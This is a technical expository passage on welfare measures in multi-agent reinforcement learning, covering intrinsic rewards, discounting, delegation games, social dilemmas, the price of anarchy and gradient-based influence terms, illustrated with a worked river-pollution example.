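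This takes polynomial time if the discount factors are "reasonably spaced", meaning that 1/(λ_i/λ_{i+1} − 1) is at most polynomial in the size of the problem for any two neighbouring discount factors. If two are very close, the less patient principal's weight falls so slowly that the search may have to cover a huge number of steps. In the paper's example, discount factors of 10/19 and 11/21 require 762 steps, and 100/199 and 101/201 require 120,324. The algorithm still finds the right answer in such cases. (Principals with exactly equal discount factors cause no difficulty, because their rewards can simply be added.)

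All of these results concern one decision-maker who sees the state. They show what a planner could achieve, but not how several agents with private observations could achieve it or why they would try.

### Rewards that welfare does not count

The identity also requires agents to maximise the same rewards that W adds up. Designers often give learning agents additional "intrinsic" rewards to change their behaviour. Hughes and colleagues made their apple collectors averse to inequality. In the one-step version of their formula, agent i maximises

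U_i = r_i − (α/(N−1)) Σ_j max(r_j − r_i, 0) − (β/(N−1)) Σ_j max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where N is the number of agents, α is the strength of something like envy and β of something like guilt. Adding these up for two agents gives the total reward minus (α + β) times the gap between them. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With those values, rewards of 1 and 21 give a sum of own objectives of 22 − 5.05 × 20 = −79, while rewards of 7 and 8 give 9.95. The total reward ranks them the other way round, 22 against 15.

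*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine social dilemma games, includes agents with a different intrinsic term. Each agent has a target ratio of the others' average reward to its own, expressed as an angle, and is penalised for missing it. With a target of 45 degrees, which means equal rewards, both river users would be penalised under careful work, because one earns 2 and the other 4. Their objectives would add up to less than the 6 units they receive.

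These terms may still improve welfare by changing what the agents do. To check whether they have, we need to add up the original rewards, because the sum of the agents' modified objectives also changes when the penalties change. The two sums can still rank joint policies in the same order. For example, if every agent receives the whole group's reward, the sum of the agents' own objectives is n times W.

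### Different beliefs

J_i and W are both expectations under the model's probabilities. If we instead define each agent's objective as its expected return under its own beliefs, the sum can include gains that will never occur.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give an example in which a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. The robot can split the cake or treat its colour as a bet, giving Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Under the bet, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so their expectations add up to 54, compared with 40 for splitting the cake. But exactly one of them gets the cake, so the expected total is 30 under any single set of probabilities. Splitting the cake therefore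 gives a higher W than the bet, even though the bet gives a higher sum of their own expectations.

Critch and Russell show that a policy that is Pareto optimal by the principals' own beliefs gives more weight over time to whoever predicted the observations better. Unequal discount factors also shift the weights over time, but on a schedule known in advance. When the weights depend on predictions, the principals are in effect betting on their beliefs. Whether a planner should honour such a bet is debatable, because both principals want it but at least one of them is badly wrong. Pitis suggests that the planner could apply its own probabilities to everyone, which would make the total equal the sum of the agents' objectives again, and that we should try to bring people's beliefs into agreement.

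### Unequal weights and missing parties

If welfare is a weighted sum, it does not generally equal the unweighted sum of the J_i. As Bahmani and colleagues note, we can fix this by multiplying each principal's rewards by the corresponding weight. This does not work for non-linear welfare functions, such as the proportional fairness that Xu and colleagues use.

W also includes only the rewards of agents in the model. Suppose the upstream user's customers gain 3 at every step of fast work but are not modelled as agents. The identity still holds for the two river users, and careful work still has higher welfare, 60 against 34. Including the customers would add 30 to the welfare of fast work, bringing it to 64 and reversing the ranking. The mathematics does not reveal this omission, because a party without a reward function is missing from both sides of the equation.

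### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

An agent may care about risk as well as its average return. One way to represent this is the entropic risk measure, which *Finding equilibria* (2025) applies to games. It values a random return X at

−(1/ρ) log E[e^(−ρX)],

where a positive ρ means aversion to risk and the value approaches the ordinary expectation as ρ goes to 0. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two agents gets 100 and which gets nothing. With ρ = 0.01, each agent values this at about 38, so the sum of their objectives is 76. A plan that gives each agent 40 for certain has a sum of 80, so it ranks higher. Welfare ranks the coin toss higher, 100 against 80. Each agent faces a risk, but the total is always 100.

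Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, study games with a broader class of objectives. They describe an agent's behaviour by its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. An ordinary return is the sum of fixed rewards for each state and action, weighted by these frequencies. Agents in these games may instead aim to match an expert's frequencies or to explore by spreading their visits evenly. The value of one more visit then depends on how often the agent goes elsewhere, so no fixed reward per step can represent the objective.

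Suppose the upstream user receives a bonus of 20 times the entropy of its action frequencies, where entropy measures how evenly they are spread. Always working carefully has zero entropy, so the sum of the agents' own objectives is still 60. Tossing a fair coin at every step has entropy 0.693, which gives a bonus of 13.9. The rewards under this policy are 25 upstream and 22 downstream, so the sum of own objectives is 60.9. The coin toss now ranks above careful work, although its welfare is only 47.

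### When transfers cancel

A payment from one agent to another changes both of their returns. It leaves W unchanged at a given joint policy if the giver loses exactly what the receiver gains, at the same step, and W counts both of them with the same weight. The payments at each step then add up to zero. (Whether such payments change what agents choose to do is a separate matter.)

Several mechanisms satisfy this condition. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), agents can give away some of their reward, and all changes must sum to zero. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent divides its reward among the group, itself included, in fractions that add up to 1. Willis and colleagues use a fixed rule in which each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the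 other n − 1 agents. Each original reward then appears in the new total with weight s + (n − 1)(1 − s)/(n − 1) = 1.

Other payments create reward. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) compares gifts deducted from the giver's reward with gifts drawn from a fixed budget. Budget gifts take nothing from the giver's reward, so agents can raise the recorded total just by handing them out. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), an incentive changes the receiver's reward by its full amount but reduces the giver's by only a tenth of that amount. In both cases, a measure of welfare should count only the rewards from the environment.

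When agents have unequal discount factors, payments between them can raise the sum of their own objectives even if the payments sum to zero at every step. Suppose the upstream user discounts at 0.9 and the downstream user at 0.2. If the upstream user lends 1 unit at step 0 and the downstream user repays 2 units at step 1, the upstream objective rises by −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8 and the downstream objective by 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6. The sum of their objectives rises by 1.4, but welfare discounted at 0.9 is unchanged because the payments cancel at each step.

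### Training objectives and reported totals

In experiments, agents often train on discounted returns while researchers report undiscounted totals. According to *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021), the undiscounted return is the real objective in most applications of reinforcement learning, but many standard control tasks use a discount factor of 0.99. Researchers discount partly because it makes training more stable (*Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, 2022).

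The difference is large in long games. With γ = 0.99, a reward at step 500 has a weight of 0.99^500, or about 0.007. An episode of Harvest lasts 1,000 steps in Hughes and colleagues' experiments, and Willis and colleagues used episodes of 2,000. An apple from the second half of an episode would therefore count in full towards an undiscounted total but hardly at all towards the discounted return.

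Suppose a lone agent in an orchard can pick one apple per step for 1,000 steps, or pick 1.2 per step and exhaust the orchard after 200. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted returns are about 100 and 104, so the agent maximises its discounted return by exhausting the orchard, even though this reduces the undiscounted total from 1,000 to 240. With only one agent, this loss can't come from a conflict of interest. A low collective total in a multi-agent experiment may likewise come partly from discounting, and not only from agents harming one another. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) gives an example in which the policy with the highest discounted return has the lowest total return.

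In practice, the training objective may also differ slightly from the discounted return. Many learning algorithms combine a critic, which estimates returns, with an actor, which adjusts the policy. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) point out that in theory both should discount, but practitioners usually leave the factor γ^t out of the actor's updates. Later decisions then influence the policy more than they would under J_i, although the critic still gives little weight to rewards that come long after a decision.

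## The best total, the total of bests, and what self-interested agents reach

Welfare equals the sum of the agents' own objectives at every joint policy, but agents who each maximise their own objective do not necessarily maximise welfare. "Optimising individual objectives" can refer to three different quantities.

- Maximal welfare, max_π Σ_i J_i(π), is the highest total that any single joint policy achieves.
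- Ideal welfare, Σ_i max_π J_i(π), is the sum of each agent's highest possible return. Each maximum may come from a different joint policy.
- Equilibrium welfare is W(π) at a Nash equilibrium.

In the river example, maximal welfare is 60, which the users reach if the upstream user always works carefully. Ideal welfare is 70, because the upstream user can get at most 30 (by working fast) and the downstream user at most 40 (when the upstream user works carefully). At the only Nash equilibrium, the upstream user always works fast and welfare is 34, which is 36 below the ideal. Always working carefully would recover 26 of the 36, but no policy can recover the other 10, because the upstream user cannot work both fast and carefully at the same step.

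### When ideal and maximal welfare are equal

Ideal welfare is never below maximal welfare. No joint policy π gives agent i more than its highest possible return, so J_i(π) ≤ max_π′ J_i(π′). Summing over the agents shows that W(π) is at most ideal welfare for every π, including the one that maximises W.

The two are equal exactly when one joint policy maximises every agent's return at once. If such a policy exists, its welfare is the ideal welfare, which no policy can exceed. For the converse, suppose the two are equal and let π* be a joint policy that maximises W. Then

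Σ_i [max_π J_i(π) − J_i(π*)] = 0.

None of these terms is negative, so all of them are zero, and π* maximises every agent's return. (The proof assumes that the maxima exist, as they do in discounted games with finitely many agents, states, actions and observations.)

Agents with a shared reward always satisfy this condition. Agents with different rewards also satisfy it if the same joint policy is best for each of them, even if they rank all the other policies differently.

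Neither quantity includes what agents lose by not sharing information. The two rescuers from the earlier example always get the same score, so their ideal and maximal welfare are both 0, although they could do better by sharing their signals.

An equilibrium's welfare cannot exceed the maximum, but a joint policy that is closer to equilibrium may have lower welfare. *Configurable Mirror Descent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures welfare and distance from equilibrium separately. It measures the distance with NashConv, the sum of what each agent could gain by switching to a best response. In the river example, always working carefully has higher welfare than always working fast, but its NashConv is 10, compared with 0 for always working fast.

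### Delegation games

The terms "maximal welfare" and "ideal welfare" come from *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024). In a delegation game, several people (the principals) each leave a decision to a machine (the agent), and the agents play a one-shot game. An agent's payoffs may differ from its principal's.

In the main example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront, but loses 3 if both take the autobahn and 2 if both take the beachfront. The passengers have their own payoffs.

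| Routes of cars 1 and 2 | Cars' payoffs | Cars' total | Passengers' payoffs | Passengers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 6 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 8 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2, 6 | 8 | 4, 6 | 10 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it at the only equilibrium, and their total is 6. Their maximal welfare is 8 and their ideal welfare is 12. Sourbut and colleagues define welfare as an average, so they give maximal welfare as 4 and ideal welfare as 6.

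The passengers, by contrast, both like the same outcome best, with car 1 on the beachfront and car 2 on the autobahn, so their ideal and maximal welfare are both 10. Their actual welfare is only 5 because the cars act on their own payoffs.

Sourbut and colleagues separate problems of control, between an agent and its principal, from problems of cooperation among the agents. They divide each into alignment, which is whether preferences agree and depends only on the payoffs, and capability, which is how well the agents play. A self-driving car might take the wrong road because its preferences differ from its passenger's, or because it cannot work out which road is best.

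An agent has full individual capability if it plays a best response to the others. Collective capability is the fraction of the gap between the worst equilibrium's welfare and maximal welfare that the agents close. Agents with full collective capability therefore reach maximal welfare even in a prisoner's dilemma, but the measure doesn't specify how they do so, whether through commitments, communication or institutions.

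Even if every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and the agents reach their own maximal welfare, the principals are guaranteed only a Pareto-optimal outcome. Their welfare may still be below its maximum, because the agents' payoffs may be on different relative scales from theirs. With imperfect alignment, agent welfare is even less informative about principal welfare. If the cars randomise so that their expected total is 7, the passengers' expected total may be as low as 5.5 or as high as 9.1, depending on which car tends to take which road.

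### Collective alignment and the gap

To measure how far the agents' preferences agree, Sourbut and colleagues first put the payoffs on a common scale. They subtract a central value c_i from agent i's payoffs u_i and divide by m_i, the size of what remains. They then define a normalised version of welfare,

μ = Σ_i (u_i − c_i) / Σ_i m_i,

which ranks outcomes in the same order as the total. If d_i is the distance between agent i's normalised payoffs and μ, collective alignment is

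CA = 1 − Σ_i m_i d_i / Σ_i m_i.

It is 1 exactly when all the agents have the same preferences over lotteries. Agents with stronger preferences have a larger m_i and so count for more.

For the two cars, the payoffs run from 0 to 6, so the central value is 3 and the size is also 3. When car 1 takes the autobahn and car 2 the beachfront, the normalised payoffs are 1 and −1/3, and μ is 1/3. If distance means the largest difference at any outcome, both cars are at distance 2/3 from μ, so CA = 1/3. (Sourbut and colleagues chose this distance to keep the arithmetic simple. Their general definition excludes it, because it can rate two agents as maximally misaligned when their preferences are not exact opposites.)

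Collective alignment limits the gap between ideal and maximal welfare. In totals rather than averages, the bound is

ideal welfare − maximal welfare ≤ K (1 − CA) Σ_i m_i,

where K depends on the choice of distance and is 1 for the distance used here. To prove it, take each agent's payoff at its own favourite outcome and replace the normalised payoff with μ. Since μ is highest where welfare is highest, the payoffs after this replacement add up to at most maximal welfare. The replacement changes agent i's payoff by at most K m_i d_i, and these errors add up to the right-hand side.

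For the cars, the bound is 2/3 × 6 = 4, which equals the gap between 12 and 8. The bound is often looser. For the passengers, the collective alignment is 5/8 and the bound is 1.5, although the gap is 0. For the river users, the collective alignment is about 0.32 and the bound is 15.7, compared with a gap of 10.

The bound does not apply to equilibrium welfare. Sourbut and colleagues give a family of games in which collective alignment approaches 1, but in the only equilibrium the agents lose almost all the welfare they could have had.

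They also tested their results on randomly generated games. In the main experiment, with about ten outcomes per game, they held three of the four measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. Low collective alignment limited the principals' welfare even when conditions were otherwise ideal. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, but the bounds became looser.

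These experiments check the theory but provide little evidence about real agents, because no agent learned anything. The program set the level of capability, then averaged over all the pure strategies consistent with that level. When Sourbut and colleagues tried to estimate the four measures from samples of play, they found capability far harder to infer than alignment, because capable agents avoid the bad outcomes that an observer would need for comparison.

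### Social dilemmas in sequential form

Suppose two users share a circular canal, so that each is upstream of the other. As on the river, each earns 3 for fast work or 2 for careful work, plus 4 whenever its own water is clean. The water starts clean, and neither user can see it. With γ = 0.9, one user's return depends on both users' policies as follows.

| | Other always careful | Other always fast |
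|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 60 | 24 |
| Always fast | 70 | 34 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, fast work raises a user's own return by 10 and lowers the other's by 36. Both users therefore always work fast and get 34 each, although they would get 60 each if both worked carefully. Ideal welfare is 140, maximal welfare is 120 and equilibrium welfare is 68.

The standard letters for these four returns are R when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for a lone defector and S for a lone cooperator. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) extended the idea to Markov games. The method is to class some policies as cooperation and others as defection, calculate their long-run returns, and check whether R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S. At least one of two further inequalities must also hold, and both do in the canal example: T > R, known as greed, and P > S, known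 as fear.

*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) sorts the classic two-player games by these motives. The returns for chicken and the stag hunt in the table are invented for comparison with the canal.

| Game | Motive to defect | R | S | T | P | Ideal | Maximal | Worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (canal) | Greed and fear | 60 | 24 | 70 | 34 | 140 | 120 | 68 |
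| Chicken | Greed | 60 | 40 | 70 | 20 | 140 | 120 | 106.7 |
| Stag hunt | Fear | 60 | 20 | 50 | 40 | 120 | 120 | 80 |

In the stag hunt, both players like mutual cooperation best, so ideal and maximal welfare are equal. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who cooperates alone gets only 20. In the worst equilibrium of chicken, each player cooperates with probability 2/3.

With more than two players, a table of returns becomes unwieldy. Hughes and colleagues use a Schelling diagram instead, which plots one player's return from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. In the notation of *OpenSocialJax* (2026), C(x) is a cooperator's average return when x of the others cooperate, and D(x) is a defector's. (Hughes and colleagues' own conditions sometimes count the player itself and sometimes do not.) A game with N players is then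 a sequential social dilemma if:

- C(N−1) > D(0), so everyone cooperating is better than everyone defecting;
- C(N−1) > C(0), so everyone cooperating is better than cooperating alone;
- D(x) > C(x) when x is small (fear), when x is large (greed), or both.

In complex games, researchers cannot derive the cooperating and defecting policies by hand. Hughes and colleagues trained them in modified versions of their games, such as one where some agents could not clean the river. *OpenSocialJax* instead gave language models the role of cooperator or defector. Its harvesting game showed both fear and greed, but its cleaning game showed only greed. In the cleaning game, apples grow only if someone cleans, so a lone cleaner earns more than it would by defecting when everyone else defects.

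Willis and colleagues use three different inequalities for a Markov social dilemma.

- Whatever the others do, welfare is higher if an agent cooperates than if it defects.
- For every agent, there is some combination of the others' policies against which it does better by defecting.
- Every agent prefers everyone cooperating to everyone defecting.

Under this definition, universal cooperation has the highest welfare of all combinations of the chosen policies, because each switch from defection to cooperation raises W. Hughes and colleagues' conditions do not guarantee this. They hold for R = 60, S = 30, T = 100 and P = 40, where the total is 130 when one player exploits the other but 120 when both cooperate. The stag hunt in the table meets Hughes and colleagues' conditions but not Willis and colleagues', because a lone cooperator lowers the total from 80 to 70.

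The river example is not a social dilemma under any of these formal definitions. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), which deals with unequal payoffs, requires R > P for each agent separately, and this condition fails for the upstream user, who does better with fast work. Careful work raises welfare but leaves that user worse off, whereas on the canal it benefits both users if both adopt it.

These definitions compare only a few chosen policies, so they do not determine the equilibria of the full game. Suppose the canal users could see their own water, and each worked carefully until the water turned dirty, then worked fast from then on. A user who switched to fast work at step 0 would gain 1 per step, a discounted total of 10, but lose 4 per step from step 2 onwards, a discounted total of 32.4. The loss exceeds the gain, so this pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium in which each user gets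 60. Letting the users see their water does not change the four returns in the canal table.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by maximal welfare, so its best possible value is 1. In the river example it is 34/60, or about 0.57. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. In the canal example, both prices are 68/120, or about 0.57, if the users cannot see their water. If they can, the price of stability rises to 1. The price of anarchy stays at about 0.57, because both users always working fast is still an equilibrium, and no equilibrium can give a user less than the 34 it can guarantee itself by always working fast.

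Many authors, including Garrido-Merchán, use the inverse ratio, which is 1.76 for the river. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) calls a Markov game a social dilemma whenever this inverse ratio exceeds 1. That definition is broader than the others, and the river meets it. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) allows the worst case to be taken over any chosen set of outcomes, which is useful because learning agents may not reach a Nash equilibrium.

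Garrido-Merchán recommends calculating the price of anarchy before blaming a training algorithm for low welfare. If trained agents do worse than the worst equilibrium, at least part of the shortfall comes from a failure in learning rather than from their incentives. A smaller shortfall may also be partly due to learning, since the game may have a better equilibrium that the agents failed to find.

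The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. If the upstream user received an extra 10 at every step regardless of its actions, the price of anarchy on the river would rise from 34/60 to 134/160, or 0.84. The users would behave as before, and the equilibrium would still fall 26 short of maximal welfare. If welfare can be zero or negative, the ratio may have no useful meaning.

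### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, W(π) = 0 for every joint policy. Every equilibrium therefore maximises welfare, but so does every other joint policy.

Suppose two players play rock, paper, scissors repeatedly with γ = 0.9, and the winner of each round gets 1 and the loser gets −1. Maximal and equilibrium welfare are both 0. Each player could get at most 10, by winning every round, so ideal welfare is 20. Collective alignment is 0, because the two players' payoffs cancel in μ.

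The price of anarchy is 0/0, which is undefined. If each player also receives 1 per round regardless of their actions, welfare is 20 under every joint policy, and the price of anarchy is 20/20 = 1. This is the best possible value, even though the players' interests are as opposed as before. Ideal welfare rises to 40, which is still 20 above maximal welfare.

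## How one agent's actions change the others' returns

The equilibrium on the river falls 26 short of maximal welfare because the upstream user ignores what its choice does to the downstream user. To isolate this effect, we can start from the identity W(π) = J_1(π) + … + J_n(π). Suppose agent i changes its policy from π_i to π′_i and the others keep theirs. Subtracting the old values from the new ones gives

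ΔW = ΔJ_i + Σ_{j≠i} ΔJ_j,

where ΔJ_j = J_j(π′_i, π_-i) − J_j(π_i, π_-i). The sum over the other agents is the influence term. When the upstream user switches from always careful to always fast, its own gain is +10, the influence term is −36 and welfare changes by −26.

This calculation holds the other agents' policies fixed, but their actions may still change if agent i's new behaviour changes what they observe.

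### The same term as a gradient

Learning algorithms usually adjust a policy in many small steps. Suppose agent i's policy depends on a list of numbers θ_i, such as the weights of a neural network, and write ∇_i for the gradient with respect to θ_i. Differentiating the identity gives

∇_i W = ∇_i J_i + Σ_{j≠i} ∇_i J_j.

A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, expresses each of these terms as an average that agents can estimate from experience. J_j is an average over all possible courses of events, weighted by their probabilities. Each probability is a product, with factors for the starting state and for every transition, observation and action. Of these, only the probabilities of agent i's own actions depend on θ_i. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so each action of agent i contributes a term ∇_i log π_i(a_i,t | h_i,t).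 This is the score function, the direction in which to move θ_i to make that action more likely. It multiplies agent j's rewards from step t onwards. Earlier rewards drop out, because the score averages to zero given everything that has already happened. The result is

∇_i J_j = E[Σ_t γ^t ∇_i log π_i(a_i,t | h_i,t) · Q_j,t],

where Q_j,t is agent j's action value: the expected discounted sum of agent j's rewards from step t onwards, given the state, all the agents' histories and the joint action.

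Every term contains agent i's score, and only the action value differs from one agent j to another. The gradient of welfare is therefore agent i's score times the sum of all agents' action values. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) uses this form for agents on a network, but averages the agents' rewards instead of adding them, which divides the welfare and its gradient by n.

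In the river example, suppose the upstream user works fast with probability p at every step. With p as the parameter, the score is 1/p after fast work and −1/(1 − p) after careful work. The average of the score times the action value is therefore the action value of fast work minus that of careful work. This difference is 1 for the upstream user's rewards and −4γ = −3.6 for the downstream user's. The discounted weights of the steps sum to 10, so the two gradients are 10 and −36. These match the changes from the full switch because both returns are linear in p here, which is not true in general.

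### What an independent learner leaves out

An independent learner trains on its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) gives an independent learner's update as the score multiplied by the difference between the agent's own return and a baseline that reduces noise. The paper notes that refinements such as better baselines, or a critic with access to everyone's information, still optimise only the agent's own return. The update contains ∇_i J_i but omits the rest of ∇_i W. In the river example, it includes the +10 but not the −36, so the learner keeps raising p while welfare falls.

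Partial observability makes the missing term ∇_i J_j hard to estimate, because agent i needs to know agent j's later rewards. An upstream water user, for example, can see neither the downstream user's rewards nor the water that determines them.

Economists call such an effect an externality, meaning a cost or benefit to someone else that the chooser neither pays for nor gets paid for. Thomas Schelling's 1973 paper on what are now called Schelling diagrams is subtitled "A Study of Binary Choices with Externalities". Taxes are one way to make the chooser pay for a harmful externality. When an externality is positive, an independent learner does too little of something useful.

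### Immediate rewards and future states

One agent can change another's return in several ways. The most direct is through the reward function, since R_j may depend on agent i's current action. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tests learning agents in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid picking up red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other agent's colour, the other loses 2 points. Taking such a coin adds 1 to the taker's reward and −2 to the influence term at the same step.

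The size of an immediate effect can depend on what the other agent is doing. In a simplified version of a wireless network from Qu and colleagues, two users share an access point. A user receives a reward of 1 when its packet gets through, but neither packet gets through if both users send at once. Suppose both always have a packet waiting. If user 1 starts sending while user 2 is silent, user 1 gains 1 per step and its influence on user 2 is zero. If user 2 is already sending at every step when user 1 starts, user 1 gains nothing and user 2 loses its reward of 1.

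This example also shows that we can't find the combined effect of several agents' changes by adding up their separate effects. Starting from silence, either user would raise welfare by 1 per step by sending alone, but if both start sending, welfare stays at 0. The influence term applies to one agent's change with the others' policies fixed, so it may be a poor guide when many agents change at once.

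The second channel is the future state, which carries all of the influence in the river example. Fast work upstream doesn't change the downstream user's reward at the same step, but lowers it by 4 one step later. Over the whole run, the upstream user gains 1/(1 − γ), and the influence on the downstream user's return is −4γ/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor | Own gain from always fast | Influence | Change in welfare |
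|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | −0.44 | +0.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | −1.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −36 | −26 |

As we saw earlier, careful work is better for welfare only if γ exceeds 0.25.

Because of the delay, comparing actions with rewards at the same step can give the wrong answer. If the upstream user alternates between careful and fast work, the water is clean exactly when that user works fast. An observer who compared the two users' records step by step would conclude that fast work raises the downstream user's reward by 4. Action values avoid this error because they include all later rewards and let us compare the two actions in the same situation.

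Agents can also benefit each other through the state. In Qu and colleagues' epidemic model, each person can give up some reward for protection against infection. A healthy person with m infected neighbours stays healthy for another step with probability (1 − β)^m, where β is the chance of catching the disease from one neighbour. With β = 0.2, this probability is 0.8 with one infected neighbour and 0.64 with two. A person who avoids infection therefore also protects the neighbours, but an independent learner weighs the lost reward only against the benefit to its own health.

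### What others observe

An agent can also affect others by changing what they know. To separate this from the other two channels, suppose that the weather, not the upstream user's work, now determines whether the water is clean. The water is clean with probability 1/2, independently at each step. The downstream user can't see the water, but can draw some, which earns 4 if it is clean and −4 if it is dirty, or wait and earn 0. The upstream user can see the water and send a signal, "clean" or "dirty", without losing any reward.

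Without a useful signal, drawing earns the downstream user 0 on average, the same as waiting. With a truthful signal, the user can draw only when the water is clean, earning 4 half the time, or an average of 2 per step. At γ = 0.9, this gives a discounted return of 20. The signal raises the user's return without changing the water or the reward function.

A signal's influence depends on the receiver's policy. If the downstream user ignores signals, the influence of a truthful signal is zero. If the downstream user draws whenever the signal is "clean", switching from random signals to truthful ones adds 2 per step, and switching from random signals to false ones subtracts 2. A downstream user who noticed that the signals were always false could reverse the rule and earn 2 per step again, but the influence term excludes such changes of policy.

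The upstream user gains nothing from telling the truth here, so an independent learner has no reason to send truthful signals.

### How influence fades with distance

The full gradient of welfare requires an action value for every agent, and each action value may depend on the states and actions of all the others. With 20 agents that each have two states and two actions, a table of one agent's action values needs 4^20 entries, or about 1.1 trillion.

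Qu and colleagues showed that much of this table is nearly redundant when agents interact only with their neighbours. In their model, each agent is a node in a network and has a local state. Its next state depends on its own action and on its own and its neighbours' current states. Its reward depends on its own state and action, and its policy uses only its own state. A change at one agent can therefore spread by at most one link per step.

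Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and r̄, and we change the current states and actions of every agent more than κ links away from agent i. Nothing about agent i's rewards can change during steps 0 to κ. From step κ + 1 onwards, each reward can change by at most r̄, so the change in agent i's action value is at most

r̄(γ^(κ+1) + γ^(κ+2) + …) = r̄γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ).

This is the exponential decay property. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) gives essentially the same proof for policies that also use the neighbours' states, and *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) still relies on the property.

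Qu and colleagues use it to build a learning algorithm in which each agent's update includes only the action values of agents within κ links. Each action value is computed only from information within κ links of the agent it belongs to. With κ = 0, the agents don't communicate and each is an independent learner. Raising κ adds the influence terms, nearest agents first, until the update contains the whole gradient of welfare, which happens at κ = 1 on the two-user river.

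The guarantee is weak for patient agents. At γ = 0.9, κ must be at least 43 before the bound falls below 1% of the highest possible return, and at γ = 0.99 it must be at least 458. These figures are for the worst case. Qu and colleagues show that influence decays at the rate γμ if the effect of every agent's initial local state also shrinks by a factor μ per step. With γ = 0.9 and μ = 0.5, the bound more than halves with every link.

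A small influence on each distant agent can still add up to a large total. If water moves along an endless line of downstream users, one per step, and never gets cleaner, one step of fast work lowers the first user's return by 3.6, the second's by 3.24, the third's by 2.92 and so on, for a total of 36. The users beyond the tenth together lose 12.6, over three times as much as the first. Qu and colleagues' bound on the gradient error applies to the average reward per agent, so the corresponding bound for W, which is a sum, is n times larger.

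The decay comes from discounting and can disappear without it. On the endless river, every user would then lose the full 4. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020) find in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* that influence need not decay when agents care only about their long-run average reward. Such systems can encode hard problems such as graph colouring.

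An agent's influence on others provably decays with distance if the agents interact weakly enough. A change in a neighbour's state, or in an agent's own state and action, can shift the probabilities of the agent's next state. If the largest possible shifts from each of these sources add up to at most ρ for every agent, with ρ below 1, then influence decays at the rate ρ. This condition is easier to meet in networks where agents have few neighbours and weak links. For example, if dirty river water has a 20% chance of clearing on each stretch between users, the expected loss k users downstream is 4 × 0.8^k, even without discounting.

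All of these results require local policies. If distant agents react to a public broadcast, a message can cross the whole network in one step, and the argument no longer works.

### Influence on actions is not influence on returns

The influence term measures what happens to the others' returns. Another line of research measures how much one agent changes what the others do. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents an extra reward for this. Agent k receives αe_k + βc_k, where e_k is its reward from the environment, α and β are weights, and

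c_k = Σ_{j≠k} D_KL[p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j)].

Here s_j is agent j's view of the environment, and the first distribution gives the probabilities of agent j's actions given the action agent k took. Agent k computes the second by averaging agent j's responses over other actions agent k could have taken. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how different the two distributions are, and is zero if they are the same. Averaged over time, c_k is the mutual information between the agents' actions, a measure of how well one predicts the other.

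This formula does not include any agent's return. In the signalling example, if the downstream user draws exactly when the signal is "clean", each signal fully determines the action, while averaging over both signals gives a 50% chance of drawing. The divergence is then log 2, or about 0.69, whether or not the signal is useful.

| Upstream signal | Influence reward per step | Downstream reward per step |
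|---|---|---|
| Always true | 0.69 | 2 |
| Random | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always false | 0.69 | −2 |

In the original river example, by contrast, the downstream user has only one action, so the upstream user always gets an influence reward of zero, even though its choice can lower the downstream user's return by 36.

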